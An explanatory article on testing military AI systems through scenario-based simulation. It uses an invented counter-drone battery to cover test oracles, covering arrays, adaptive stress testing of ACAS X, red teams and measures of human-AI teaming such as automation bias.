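# Testing military AI systems with scenario-based simulation, from design to accident investigation

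## What is simulated, and why the whole system is tested

Scenario-based simulation tests a weapon, vehicle or decision aid by running it through specified missions in a partly or wholly artificial world. Armed forces use it on systems that contain AI because they cannot stage thousands of real air raids to test the software. *Definitions and Perspectives* (US National Academies, 2023) lists target tracking from sensor data, flight planning and autonomous weapons among the military uses of AI. Most of the published guidance on testing military AI systems is American, and much of the vocabulary comes from the US Department of Defense.

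A *scenario* describes a course of events and specifies the mission, the surroundings, the opponent, and any faults the testers want to inject. For example, a supply convoy might cross a bridge at night while the enemy jams its radios. The *operating envelope* is the range of conditions in which a force intends to use the system. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of an autonomous surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS and was built for a low-intensity conflict, but which commanders later need in a war where GPS does not work. The aircraft is then outside its operating envelope, and the old test results no longer cover it.

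The *human-machine team* is the operators, the AI and the equipment, treated as one system under test. For example, a pilot, the aircraft and the software that marks suspected threats on the cockpit display form one team. *Evolving LVC to Include Evaluation of Human-AI Teaming Dynamics* (Loper and Sitterle, 2023) uses "teaming" only for relationships that designers build deliberately so that people and AI achieve more together than either could alone. Testers need the wider meaning because a crew that works badly with its software will still use it in combat.

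Engineers use *developmental testing* during design to find faults and check specifications. *Operational testing* checks whether the system works for its mission when typical users operate it in realistic conditions. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), the US Air Force has traditionally tested aircraft in these two separate phases. The first centres on safety of flight and the second on tactics, and an aircraft that fails the second goes back to the first. The National Academies' committee thinks this sequence served most weapons well for 70 years but fails for AI, because developers have to keep retraining and retesting AI after it enters service.

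### Live, virtual and constructive

Test staff sort simulations by which people and equipment are real. In a *live* simulation, real people use real equipment, as when a pilot flies an actual jet on a practice mission. It counts as a simulation because the mission is pretend. In a *virtual* simulation, a real pilot uses a flight simulator. In a *constructive* simulation, both the pilot and the jet are software. Loper and Sitterle quote the 1992 motto of a Pentagon advisory board, "Everything is simulation except combat," and trace the three-part scheme to a 1991 paper by General Paul Gorman on army training.

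The scheme has no name for simulated people using real equipment, because there were no examples in 1991. Loper and Sitterle suggest the AlphaDogfight trial run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which an AI pilot beat an experienced human one. But the AI's F-16 was also simulated, so the example doesn't quite fit. The X-62A VISTA fits better because it is a real aircraft. The Department of Defense names it as a stand-in on which testers can try out autonomy software before installing it in the intended platform.

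A simulation in which real operators make the decisions is a *human-in-the-loop test*. (The same phrase also describes a weapon whose design requires a human decision.) Such a test must run in real time because people cannot speed up their thinking, whereas a constructive simulation can run as fast as the computers allow.

### An invented counter-drone battery

The following system is fictional, and its numbers are made up for the calculations. An air-defence battery guards an airfield against small drones. Its radar produces *tracks*, each a running estimate of where one object is and how it is moving. An AI classifier gives every track one of four labels (hostile drone, friendly drone, crewed aircraft, bird) and a confidence between 0 and 1. The AI cannot fire. The launcher releases an interceptor only when two operators at a console have both approved that shot.

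The radar detects a small drone 3 kilometres away. At 50 metres per second, it will arrive in 60 seconds. The AI takes the first 5 seconds to classify it, and the interceptor must launch at least 15 seconds before the drone arrives, so the crew has 40 seconds to decide. The operating envelope covers up to eight drones at once, by day or night, in anything up to moderate rain. If eight arrive together and the crew handles them one at a time, it has 5 seconds to decide on each.

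### One run from start to finish

Suppose the testers choose a virtual simulation, in which two real operators use a copy of the console and everything outside the shelter is simulated. Loper and Sitterle divide any simulation into objects, events, behaviour, environment, time and data, and all six appear within the first minute.

The run starts at dusk, in light rain, with two hostile drones 3 kilometres to the north. A friendly drone is returning from the north-east at the same distance and speed, but its transponder, the radio that transmits its identity, has failed. The set-up file specifies these initial conditions and also fixes the random noise in the simulated radar, so that a second crew can later start with the same picture.

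The simulator next generates input for the AI. A model of the radar calculates what the real one would report about each object (range, bearing, speed, strength of echo), adds noise, leaves out an occasional reading, and passes the result on in the real radar's format. The classifier is the same software that would be used in the field, running on this artificial input. All later results therefore depend on how well the radar model imitates the real radar. Checking a simulation against the real world in this way is called validation.

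At 5 seconds the AI labels all three tracks "hostile drone", with confidences of 0.97, 0.94 and 0.71. The third label is wrong. The operators approve the first shot at 14 seconds and the second at 22. Neither of them opens the list of friendly flights, which is available on another screen, and they approve the third shot at 33 seconds.

Each time the crew approves a shot, the simulated world changes. The program flies a model interceptor, calculates whether it hits, and turns a destroyed drone into falling debris that returns its own radar echoes. By the time the crew turns to the third track, the AI's input includes clutter from the crew's first shot, and its confidence in the wrong label has gradually risen to 0.83. Stored test recordings don't include this feedback, because nothing the AI outputs or the crew does can alter the next recording.

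Throughout the run, the simulator logs the true position of every object, the data that reached the AI, each label, what the console displayed, and each button press with its time. Afterwards, the *test oracle*, the rule that decides whether the behaviour in a run was acceptable, is applied to the log. For this battery it has three conditions: no hostile drone reaches the airfield, nobody shoots at a friendly aircraft, and every launch has two approvals. The run meets the first and third conditions but breaks the second, so it fails.

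This oracle was easy to write because the scenario has a right answer, but many scenarios do not. The Department of Defense lists the analysis of complex scenarios with no obvious best solution among its data problems. Before the computer can score a run in which an unidentified track is ten seconds from a full hangar, someone has to decide whether the crew should hold fire.

The testers could also have replaced the operators with a few lines of code, such as a rule that approves nine in ten "hostile" labels after six seconds, and made thousands of runs overnight. But the rule would be their own guess about how a crew behaves, and even thousands of runs would not show whether it was right.

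### What the classifier's score leaves out

Testing the classifier by itself is far cheaper than testing the whole system. The main figure reported is usually *accuracy*, the share of labels that are correct. Suppose that of 1,000 recorded tracks, 880 are birds, 100 are hostile drones and 20 are friendly drones. A classifier that labels every bird and hostile drone correctly, but calls all 20 friendly drones hostile, has an accuracy of 98%.

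The natural reply is that a competent tester would report the errors for each class separately and spot the problem at once. That is true, and it repairs half of the defect. The other half is the crew. Suppose that with 40 seconds per track the operators check the flight list and catch 19 of the 20 wrong labels, while with 5 seconds per track they catch 10. The same classifier with the same errors then leads to one friendly drone shot down in quiet conditions and ten in a mass attack. No statistic about the classifier distinguishes the two cases. (The catch rates are invented too. Real ones have to come from tests with real operators, and measuring how operators perform is a craft of its own.)

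A less accurate classifier might do less harm if operators notice its mistakes, for instance when it labels a bird as a crewed aircraft at an impossible speed. Choosing the more accurate of two classifiers can therefore put the more harmful one in the battery.

The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems makes the same point by assigning *measures of performance*, such as accuracy, to the AI and *measures of effectiveness*, which concern the mission, to the whole system. Once the AI is part of a platform, the evaluation must include the mission and the people. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests, lets testers examine the model alone but also requires them to evaluate how it interacts with the other components, the human-machine team and the complete system. The guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act, so it applies to the invented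 battery only by analogy, because the battery's AI only advises. The manual applies more directly because it covers AI-enabled systems in general and concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as a track classifier typically does.

People are only one source of problems where the parts of a system meet. The Department of Defense also warns that subsystems can appear to work well separately but prove ineffective or inconsistent together. In the battery, a radar that updates a track every two seconds and a classifier that expects an update every second could each pass its own test but fail to work properly together.

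Component tests are still useful. They are quick, they expose bad models early, and they help testers diagnose failures in whole-system runs, which can have many causes. When the crew shot down the friendly drone, the classifier had mislabelled it, the operators had not checked, and somebody had put the flight list on a screen that is easy to ignore. A tester who already knows the classifier's error rates can begin to separate these causes. But component tests cannot measure how often this battery, with these soldiers in it, shoots at its own side, which is the number a commander would want.

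### Why nobody can test every case

Loper and Sitterle call testing a system in all possible states "impossible or infeasible". This was also true of older weapons, and it is easy to misidentify what machine learning changes.

Programmers write the procedure that conventional software follows, but in machine learning they write a training process that produces the procedure. Training gives a model many examples and corrects its wrong outputs by changing its *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside it. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and they generally have no straightforward interpretation, so engineers can't find the rule by reading the code. A vehicle's vision component might pass its tests on stop signs while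 actually responding to a certain shade of red, and then halt the vehicle for anything of that colour.

Engineers can fire a conventional shell at elevations of 40 and 50 degrees and calculate what happens at 45 because they know the physics, so a few tests cover many cases. They have no such theory for a learned classifier, whose output can be sensitive to small changes in input. If it labels objects correctly in light rain and in heavy rain, that is some evidence, but no guarantee, that it will do so in moderate rain. I think this difficulty of interpolating between tests matters more than the number of cases. The difference from conventional systems is one of degree, since the Department of Defense concedes that large conventional programs can also be nearly impossible to analyse comprehensively.

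Training data cannot close the gaps either. The National Academies say that each sample in a data set must be a legitimate input and that the samples together must cover all possible inputs. They consider the second requirement much harder to meet. Nobody can record events that have not happened yet, and the National Academies judge that a deployed model is certain to meet conditions its training data did not contain. In older systems, a human operator would notice the unusual case and adjust. The battery's two humans might still do that if they have more than five seconds.

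There are also too many possible scenarios to test them all. Weather, terrain, clutter, enemy tactics and the behaviour of friendly forces each break down into many separate factors, and the Department of Defense estimates that their combinations could easily number in the billions to trillions. For the invented battery, 15 conditions (wind, rain, number of drones and so on) with just 5 settings each would give 5¹⁵, or about 30.5 billion scenarios. At one minute per scenario, a single crew working nonstop would need about 58,000 years. A constructive simulation on 1,000 computers, each running at 100 times real speed, would need about seven months, but it would include no real operators and would test only 5 wind speeds out of a continuous range. The developers would probably also have retrained the classifier in the meantime. Because training involves chance, even retraining on identical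 data can produce a different model, and test results for the old one do not automatically apply to it.

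## How test scenarios are built and selected

Testers can run only a tiny share of the scenarios a system might meet, so the results depend heavily on which ones they pick. They first have to define the full set by listing the tasks in the mission, the factors that could change the outcome, and the events that count as failure.

### From a mission to a list of factors

The Department of Defense advises test teams to break a mission down until they know what the system must do, where, when, with whom and how. For the invented counter-drone battery, "protect the airfield" becomes detecting an object, tracking it, classifying it, comparing it with the list of friendly flights, approving a shot and launching. For each task, the team writes down the decision, the information it requires, the conditions in which it has to work, and a criterion for judging it. The team can then quickly find gaps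 in its scenarios. For example, if no friendly aircraft are flying, the crew never has to consult the flight list, however many hostile drones attack.

The team then lists the factors that could change the outcome of each task. The Department warns that factors defined too broadly or too narrowly make good coverage harder. For the battery, "weather" is too broad because rain clutters the radar picture while wind changes how drones fly, and "raindrop diameter" is too narrow. Some factors are also hard to set. A tester can type in a rain rate, but testing a crew after 12 hours on duty requires people who have just worked that long.

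Each factor needs a range, which usually comes from the operating envelope, and a few *levels*, the settings that testers will actually try. The battery's list might look like this:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Hostile drones | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| Drone speed (metres per second) | 20, 30, 40, 50 |
| Rain | none, drizzle, light, moderate |
| Wind | calm, light, fresh, strong |
| Time of day | dawn, noon, dusk, midnight |
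| Birds in radar range | 0, 10, 50, 200 |
| Friendly drones in the air | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Friendly transponders | working, intermittent, wrong code, failed |
| Radar | normal, missing reports, slow updates, blind sector |
| Crew's hours on duty | 1, 4, 8, 12 |

The number of friendly drones starts at 1 because the transponder setting would have no effect without them. No method of choosing runs can test a condition that is missing from the list.

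A computer can't run a row of ten settings until testers fill in the details. They have to turn "four hostile drones at dusk in light rain" into four starting positions, four routes, a rain rate in millimetres per hour, and a *seed*, the number that starts the simulator's random-number generator and so fixes all its noise. Many different runs match the same ten settings. In one, the friendly drone flies home alone, and in another it happens to pass 50 metres behind a hostile one. Testers therefore need several runs for each row, or they may mistake an effect of the drones' chance positions for an effect of the rain.

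### Writing the oracle

Civil aviation has an unusually clear test oracle. ACAS X is cockpit software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its testers count a failure when there is a near mid-air collision, meaning that two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. But this criterion isn't enough on its own, because software that warned pilots constantly would prevent more collisions and be unbearable to fly with. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) cites an evaluation on 293,101 simulated encounters in which the older system, TCAS, gave 252,656 alerts and ACAS X gave 121,267, an improvement that a count of near collisions alone would not show.

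Tactical decisions are much harder to score. Suppose two hostile drones approach, one heading for the fuel store and one for the runway, and the battery has three interceptors left. One experienced officer would fire once at each drone and keep the third interceptor in reserve. Another would fire twice at the drone heading for the fuel store, because a fire there could close the airfield for a week. If the oracle accepts only one of these actions as correct, a good crew that chose the other would fail the test.

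The testers could instead fail a crew only for certain outcomes, such as shooting down a friendly aircraft or losing a fuel store. This rule would pass both officers' plans, but it would also pass crews that were merely lucky. If nine in ten unidentified tracks in the test scenarios are hostile, a crew that shoots at every unidentified track without checking will pass nine times out of ten.

Testers can separate judgement from luck by pausing a run at the moment of decision and continuing it many times from that point. Each time, they give the unknown track a different true identity that is consistent with what the crew could see. They then score the decision by how often it ends badly. This takes hundreds of runs per decision and some assumption about what the crew does next. The score also doesn't settle how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid losing one hangar, which is a question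 for commanders.

It takes less work to ask several officers, before anyone sees the crew's choice, which actions they would accept. Where they disagree, the oracle should accept the whole range of their answers. Testers can also check a classifier for consistency without knowing the right answer. If they rotate the entire battery scenario by 90 degrees, radar included, the classifier's labels should stay the same. This check catches erratic behaviour, but a classifier that is wrong in the same way from every direction will pass it.

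Some AI models also lack right answers to test against. The Department of Defense points out that reinforcement learning, in which a model makes a sequence of choices to reach a goal, has no known correct output for each input. For example, a tester can check whether a classifier's label of "bird" was correct, but has no correct answer to compare with an autonomous aircraft's left turn.

### Vignettes, experiments and coverage

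The oldest way to choose scenarios is to ask experts for *vignettes*, short stories about a plausible mission. An officer who has defended an airfield might suggest an attack during a shift change, a scenario that no formula would produce from the table above. Commanders also find vignettes easy to understand, and a few dozen may be all that a test with real crews can run. But experts draw on past operations and on their idea of how the system works, and a learned classifier may fail for reasons that match neither.

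A *designed experiment* varies the factors in a way that lets testers separate their effects. Suppose the crew wrongly approves 2 shots per 100 tracks with few drones in dry weather, 4 with few drones in rain, 5 with many drones in dry weather, and 16 with many drones in rain. Rain then adds 2 errors when there are few drones and the crew has time, but 11 when there are many and it doesn't. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on another. If the testers had run every mass attack in rain and every small one in dry weather, they would have seen only the 2 and the 16, and couldn't have told whether rain, the number of drones or both caused the extra errors.

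Department of Defense regulations require statistical methods for designing tests. The department also recommends testing in sequence, so that early results help testers decide which runs to do next. The usual statistical designs work best when a system's response changes gradually between the tested levels of each factor, but testers cannot assume this of a learned classifier.

*Combinatorial coverage* is based on the assumption that most failures need only a few factors to coincide. Testers therefore need only a set of runs in which every pair of levels from any two factors occurs at least once, rather than a run for every possible combination. The table of these runs is called a covering array.

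For the battery, ten factors with four levels each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, which would take about two years to test at one minute each. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten factors, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels, which makes 720 pairs to cover. Each run covers 45 of them, one for each pair of factors, so covering them all takes at least 720 / 45 = 16 runs.

Sixteen runs are not enough, because with ten factors some pairs must occur more than once. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) lists 21 runs as the minimum for seven four-level factors. Ten factors need at least as many, since deleting three columns from a ten-factor array leaves a valid array for seven. Colbourn (2013) printed an array that covers fifteen four-level factors in 26 runs, and any ten of its columns can be used for the battery. The smallest array for the battery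 therefore has between 21 and 26 runs. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that the sizes of optimal arrays are generally unknown. This matters little to testers, since Colbourn's array takes 26 minutes to run.

NIST's *Covering Array Library* (2016) provides ready-made arrays for systems in which every factor has the same number of levels, but says that most problems don't meet this condition. For example, a transponder might have two settings and the wind six levels, in which case testers have to compute their own array.

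Pairwise coverage can miss any failure that needs three factors at once. Suppose the crew shoots down a friendly drone only when eight hostile drones attack, the friendly transponder sends a wrong code, and the crew has been on duty for 12 hours. The 26 runs include every pair of these conditions but may never include all three together. The battery has 120 sets of three factors, each with 64 combinations of levels, for a total of 7,680 triples. Each run covers 120 triples, so 26 runs can cover at most 3,120, or 41%. Covering every triple would take at least 64 runs.

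The array can also miss failures that involve only one or two factors. If a combination causes a failure in one run out of ten, a single run will miss it nine times out of ten. Some failures also depend on timing that the table of factors doesn't include, such as whether the friendly drone crosses behind a hostile one just as the radar skips a reading.

### Random sampling

Testers can also draw scenarios at random, in proportion to how often they expect each condition to occur. Random sampling finds combinations of conditions that nobody would have chosen, and it is the natural basis for estimating how often a system fails, although turning failure counts into risk estimates has its own difficulties. But mature systems rarely fail, so almost all the computing time goes to simulations that end safely. Lee and colleagues report an evaluation of nearly 6 million simulated encounters in which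 the probability of a near mid-air collision with ACAS X was 1.744 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 5,700.

Engineers who train AI often use a different kind of randomness called *domain randomisation*, in which an algorithm varies the lighting, terrain, sensor noise and positions of objects within set ranges. In 2025 the Department of Defense recommended an automated version for testing too. This method produces far more variety than people could write by hand. But testers choose the ranges, and conditions may be more or less common in the simulated runs than in the field. For example, if the transponder has failed in half the simulated runs but in only one in a thousand real flights, the share of runs that fail doesn't show what share of missions will fail.

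### Searching for likely failures

Random sampling doesn't use the results of earlier runs, even near misses, to choose later ones. *Adaptive stress testing*, which Lee and colleagues developed, lets a program choose the random events in a simulation and learn from each run which choices bring the system closer to failure. The program leaves the system under test unchanged and controls only the *disturbances*, meaning anything uncertain in the surroundings, such as gusts, sensor noise or another pilot's turns.

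A program with that much control can nearly always cause a crash. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test car's lane at the last moment, which no driver or software could survive. They therefore look for the most likely path to failure, using a model of how probable each disturbance is. If x is the disturbance at a given step, s is the state of the simulation and p(x | s) is the probability density of x in that state, the aim is to

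maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ), on condition that the run ends in a failure.

The program pursues this aim through a *reward*, a number it tries to make as large as possible over a run:

- at every step before the end, log p(x | s);
- at the end, if the system has failed, a fixed bonus;
- at the end, if it has not failed, −d, where d is the *miss distance*, a measure of how close the run came to failure.

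Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the one with the highest total is the most likely. Suppose two battery runs both end with a friendly drone shot down. In the first, the disturbances had probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.002 and have logarithms that add up to −6.2. In the second, they were 0.01, 0.01 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.00005 and give −9.9. Both runs earn the same bonus, so the first has the higher total and the program keeps it. Before any run has failed, the miss distance lets the program tell a near miss from an uneventful flight. For the battery, it could be the closest that any interceptor came to a friendly aircraft.

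The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the ACAS X prototype as compiled software that hid its internal state, so the testing program could not jump to an interesting moment and continue from there. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) adds that the simulator contained models of sensors, aircraft and pilots and was too complicated to control piece by piece. The testing program therefore chose a random seed for each step. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same run, so the program could return to any moment by replaying the seeds that led there.

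To choose the seeds, Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds up a branching record of the sequences it has tried:

1. Reset the simulator to the same starting state.
2. At each point already in the tree, decide whether to try a new seed. The program does so only while the number of seeds tried there is below 0.5 × N^0.85, where N is the number of visits to that point. After 100 visits the limit is about 25 seeds, so most visits go back to seeds already tried.
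3. Otherwise, take the known seed with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n). Here Q is the average reward that followed that seed, n is how often the program has chosen it, and c is a constant that sets how strongly the search favours seeds it has rarely tried.
4. On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, add it, and continue with random seeds until the run ends.
5. Add up the rewards, update Q for every seed along the path, and save the run if it is the best so far. Then start again.

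Lee and colleagues began with 100 encounters between two aircraft, both carrying ACAS X. The starting positions came from a statistical model of radar data covering the whole US airspace. The program ran each encounter 2,000 times, with at most 50 steps per run, and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100. It also ran 100 encounters in which three aircraft flew towards the same point, 1,000 times each, and found a near mid-air collision in 25. Random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time.

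The program found no collision in 82 encounters, but this does not prove that none was possible, because a search can miss failures.

In several of the failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a simulated pilot took to react, so the aircraft told to climb began its climb from below the other one. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting messages from one another and followed the same climb rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Most of the failures had more than one cause, typically a turn, a climb and unlucky timing together, and pairwise coverage tends to miss such combinations.

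Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side on the same seeds and rewarded the program for making one fail while the other stayed safe. Testers can use the same technique to check whether an update introduced new faults. Across 2,700 starting situations, the program found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed, and these came from 10 situations. With the roles reversed, it found 39 paths, from 22 situations, on which only TCAS failed. ACAS X was safer overall, but it tended to warn later. This reduced unnecessary alerts but sometimes left too little time when aircraft were climbing or descending fast.

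The researchers reviewed these failures and judged many to be very rare in operation. In some, the pilot steered against the advisory for the whole reaction time before obeying it. In others, an aircraft flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards the other aircraft. In reality an earlier traffic alert would have warned the pilots, but the simulator had no such alerts. For one encounter, it was unclear how the aircraft could have reached their starting positions. The simulation was also too easy in places, with noise-free sensors and pilots who always obeyed in the end. "Most likely" therefore means most likely according to the disturbance model, and people who know the operation still have to review the results.

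The method doesn't require knowledge of the system's internal workings, so it suits a classifier whose parameters nobody can interpret. But it takes thousands of runs, too many for real operators. For the battery, the program would have to search against a scripted crew, and the testers would then replay the worst cases with soldiers at the console. The Department of Defense recommends alternating in this way between fast simulations that cover a wide range of scenarios and a few slower, more accurate tests that check the results.

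### Boundaries and surrogate models

Adaptive stress testing finds individual failures, but commanders often want to know where good performance ends. *Boundary testing* looks for the conditions in which a small change turns success into failure.

Take the battery with four hostile drones arriving together and a scripted crew that needs 8 seconds for each, or 32 seconds in total. With the battery's detection range of 3,000 metres and the 20 seconds that classification and launch take up, the crew has 3,000/v − 20 seconds when the drones fly at v metres per second. Suppose the testers don't know this formula and only see that the crew succeeds at 40 metres per second and fails at 80. They try the midpoint, 60, and it fails. At 50 the crew succeeds, as it does at 55 and at 57.5, and at 58.75 it fails. Five runs have narrowed a gap of 40 metres per second to 1.25. (The formula puts the boundary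 at 57.7.)

This halving works because there is one factor and one boundary. With ten factors, the boundary becomes a surface, and a learned classifier may also fail in isolated areas inside the safe region. The Department's guidebook lists several tools that search for areas where the output changes steeply, including the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which researchers built for unmanned vehicles.

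Such tools often rely on a *surrogate model*, a quick statistical approximation of the slow simulation. Testers run the full simulation on, say, 1,000 combinations, which takes about 17 hours at a minute each, and fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the ten factors. The formula can then estimate the outcomes of all 1,048,576 combinations in seconds. Testers run the full simulation again where the predicted result is close to the pass mark or the prediction is least certain, then refit the formula with the new results.

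For a large simulation, the Department suggests fitting a separate surrogate to each component and linking them. It also advises testers to check for overfitting, in which a surrogate matches the runs it was fitted to but predicts new ones badly. With AI, a surrogate can also hide failures, because it fills the gaps between runs with a smooth curve. If the classifier fails only in a narrow band of rain rates that no run covered, the surrogate will wrongly predict that the band is safe. Testers should therefore use some runs in regions where the surrogate predicts no trouble.

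### Opponents and generated scenarios

None of the methods described so far includes an enemy who thinks. A *scripted opponent* follows fixed rules, such as "approach from the north, and turn back if two drones are lost". Testers can run it thousands of times and compare two versions of the software fairly, because it does the same thing in the same circumstances. A *red team* is a group of people whose job is to defeat the system. After a few runs against the battery, the team might notice that the crew handles tracks one at a time, and start sending cheap decoys ten seconds before the real attack.

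Red teams find weaknesses that scripted tests don't cover, but they are slow and costly, and two teams will try different attacks. Their success rate depends on their own skill as well as the system's performance. Testers can record a red team's attack and add it to the scripts, though the recorded attack won't adapt when developers change the software. The Department recommends using red teams even after a system enters service. It also cautions that simulated enemies are based on assumptions about the adversary that may be wrong.

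Searching for *likely* failures also makes less sense when a scenario includes an enemy. Pilots near an airport are not trying to collide, so testers can reasonably ignore manoeuvres that pilots almost never make. But an attacker who discovers that a strange zigzag confuses the classifier will fly it every time, however rare it was in past recordings. When testers use adaptive stress testing in scenarios with an enemy, they should keep the probability model for weather and sensor noise, but limit the enemy's moves only by what its drones can physically do and what it could know.

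This difference limits how much armed forces can borrow from the car industry, where much simulation-based testing developed. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a German research institute, argues that civilian methods are a sound starting point but still need validation in contested conditions. It proposes establishing adversarial testing in 2026 and 2027, and trials in realistic operational conditions with human-machine teams by 2030.

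Language models can also generate scenarios. Given an incident report, a model can draft the positions, routes and timings for a set-up file, then write fifty variations. This saves work, but a fluent draft may still contain unrealistic events, such as a drone turning more sharply than its airframe allows or an enemy avoiding the radar's blind sector for no reason. Software can reject the impossible turns. To find subtler faults, testers can compare the speeds, spacing and timing in generated attacks with those in recorded ones, or mix the two and ask officers to pick out the generated attacks.

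Both comparisons penalize novelty. A generated attack that resembles no recorded attack may be unrealistic, or it may be one the enemy hasn't tried yet, and only someone who knows the enemy's equipment and habits can judge which. A collection of realistic scenarios can also be unrepresentative. A language model could write 1,000 believable attacks and set 900 of them at night, only because night attacks are common in the stories it was trained on.

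## Testing operators and AI together

Once a search has found scenarios in which a scripted crew fails, testers have to replay them with real people. Many military systems depend on an operator to correct the machine's mistakes, yet Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) warn in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* that the field generally doesn't test this assumption effectively. They add that testers often ignore the opposite failure, in which an operator overrules a machine that was right. Their paper records a panel of American, British, Australian and Singaporean specialists at the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul.

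### Designing the experiment

Testers first need operators from the units that will receive the system, with the same mix of rank and experience as those units. Engineers who helped design the battery's console know where the flight list is and why it matters, so they will make fewer mistakes than a soldier who joined the unit last month. Using volunteers can also bias the result, because people who like new technology may be more likely to volunteer.

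The operators then take the course that crews will take in service. If that course spends ten minutes on the AI's known weaknesses, the test crews should get the same ten minutes and no extra briefing from the developers. They also practise until their scores stop improving. Otherwise, a crew that works first without the AI and then with it will improve partly through practice, and the testers will credit the AI with the whole improvement. As a further precaution, testers can have half of the crews work with the AI first.

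A full comparison has three conditions: operators without the AI, the AI without operators, and both together. For the battery, the human-only console shows tracks without labels. In the AI-only condition, a simulated launcher fires at every track labelled "hostile drone", which the real launcher cannot do. Suppose crews alone decide correctly on 85 of 100 tracks, the AI alone on 90, and the two together on 88. Without the AI-only condition, the testers would see that the AI helps the crew, but they would miss that the AI decides correctly more often without the crew. The army may still have reason to keep the crew. The team's 12 mistakes may be missed drones while the AI's 10 include shots at friendly aircraft, and law or policy may require a human decision.

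Testers plant AI errors because a good classifier makes too few of its own. They can overwrite a correct label with a wrong one, or build a scenario in which the real classifier fails, such as the friendly drone with a dead transponder. Overwriting gives testers exact control over the errors, but it can produce mistakes that the real classifier would never make.

Testers also have to decide how often to plant errors. If the classifier mislabels one track in 200 and the testers want ten errors per crew, each crew has to work through 2,000 tracks. If the testers instead make one label in ten wrong, the crew may soon learn to check everything, which a crew in the field has no reason to do. A long run of correct labels followed by a single error is more realistic, but it surprises each crew only once.

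Finally, the testers vary the crew's workload and the information available to it. A simple design for the battery has four combinations: two or eight drones, with the link to the flight list working or cut. The testers should also run stale data separately, because a crew that still sees a ten-minute-old list may make more mistakes than one that can tell the link is cut.

### Measuring the team

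The *mission outcome* is the result that the test oracle scores, such as hangars lost and friendly aircraft shot down. Ranking systems by mission outcome can reverse a ranking based on the AI alone. Helmer and colleagues compare a 95% reliable AI whose operators struggle to repair its errors with a 90% reliable AI that has a more effective team. If the first team repairs one error in five and the second repairs four in five, 4% of decisions stay wrong with the first team and 2% with the second.

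*Time to intervene* runs from when the crew could first have known that something was wrong to when it acted. For the friendly drone, it starts when the wrong label appears, because the flight list already contradicts the label. Crews that never act have no time to record, and leaving them out makes the average misleading. If four crews in ten stop the wrong shot after 12 seconds and the other six approve it, the average is 12 seconds even though most crews approved the wrong shot. Testers should therefore also report the share of crews that intervened before the launch.

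*Workload* is the demand that a task places on a person's attention and effort. The most common measure is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that operators fill in after a run. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance from 0 to 100. On the performance scale, a higher number means worse performance. An operator who answers 80, 10, 90, 70, 55 and 40 has a moderate average of 57.5, despite rating time pressure at 90. Since people remember a run imperfectly, testers often add a measure taken during it. They might ask the operator to press a button whenever a light comes on, and treat slower presses as a sign that the main task leaves less attention to spare. Eye trackers record where the operator looked, including whether they glanced at the flight list.

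*Situation awareness* is knowing what is going on and what will happen next. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley introduced the standard test for it in 1988, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. It works by freezing the simulation and asking questions:

1. Before the run, the testers choose several moments at which to stop, and keep them secret from the crew.
2. At each one the simulation freezes and every screen goes blank.
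3. The operators answer questions of three kinds. Some concern perception ("How many tracks are there?"), some comprehension ("Which of them could be friendly?") and some prediction ("Which will reach the airfield first?").
4. The run resumes, and the testers later mark the answers against the simulator's log.

A crew that shoots down every hostile drone but can't say which track was friendly was probably lucky. In AI tests, though, freezing the simulation to ask questions can change what the crew does. After someone asks which tracks could be friendly, an operator is more likely to open the flight list. Testers can reduce the problem by mixing in many irrelevant questions, or by doing some runs without freezes and comparing the results.

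*Calibrated trust* is reliance that follows the AI's actual accuracy. A questionnaire can record how much operators believe they trust a system, but their decisions are better evidence of how much they rely on it. Suppose four crews each see 100 tracks that the AI has labelled "hostile drone", of which 90 are hostile and 10 are friendly.

| Crew | Correct labels approved (of 90) | Wrong labels approved (of 10) | Total approved |
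|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 9 | 98 |
| B | 86 | 2 | 88 |
| C | 54 | 1 | 55 |
| D | 81 | 9 | 90 |

Crew A relies on the AI too much. Crew C relies on it too little and lets 36 hostile drones through. Crew B is well calibrated. Crew D approves 90% of the labels, which matches the AI's accuracy, but it approves right and wrong labels at the same rate, so its checking adds nothing. Testers therefore have to report approvals of right and wrong labels separately. They should also split the figures by condition, because if the classifier gets worse in rain, a calibrated crew checks more often in rain.

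### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its reliability justifies. An operator in the battery may show it by approving the shot without opening the flight list, or by opening the list, seeing the friendly drone there, and approving anyway because the AI's confidence is high. A more prominent flight list could help in the first case but not in the second. The simulator's log of screens opened and buttons pressed helps testers tell the two cases apart.

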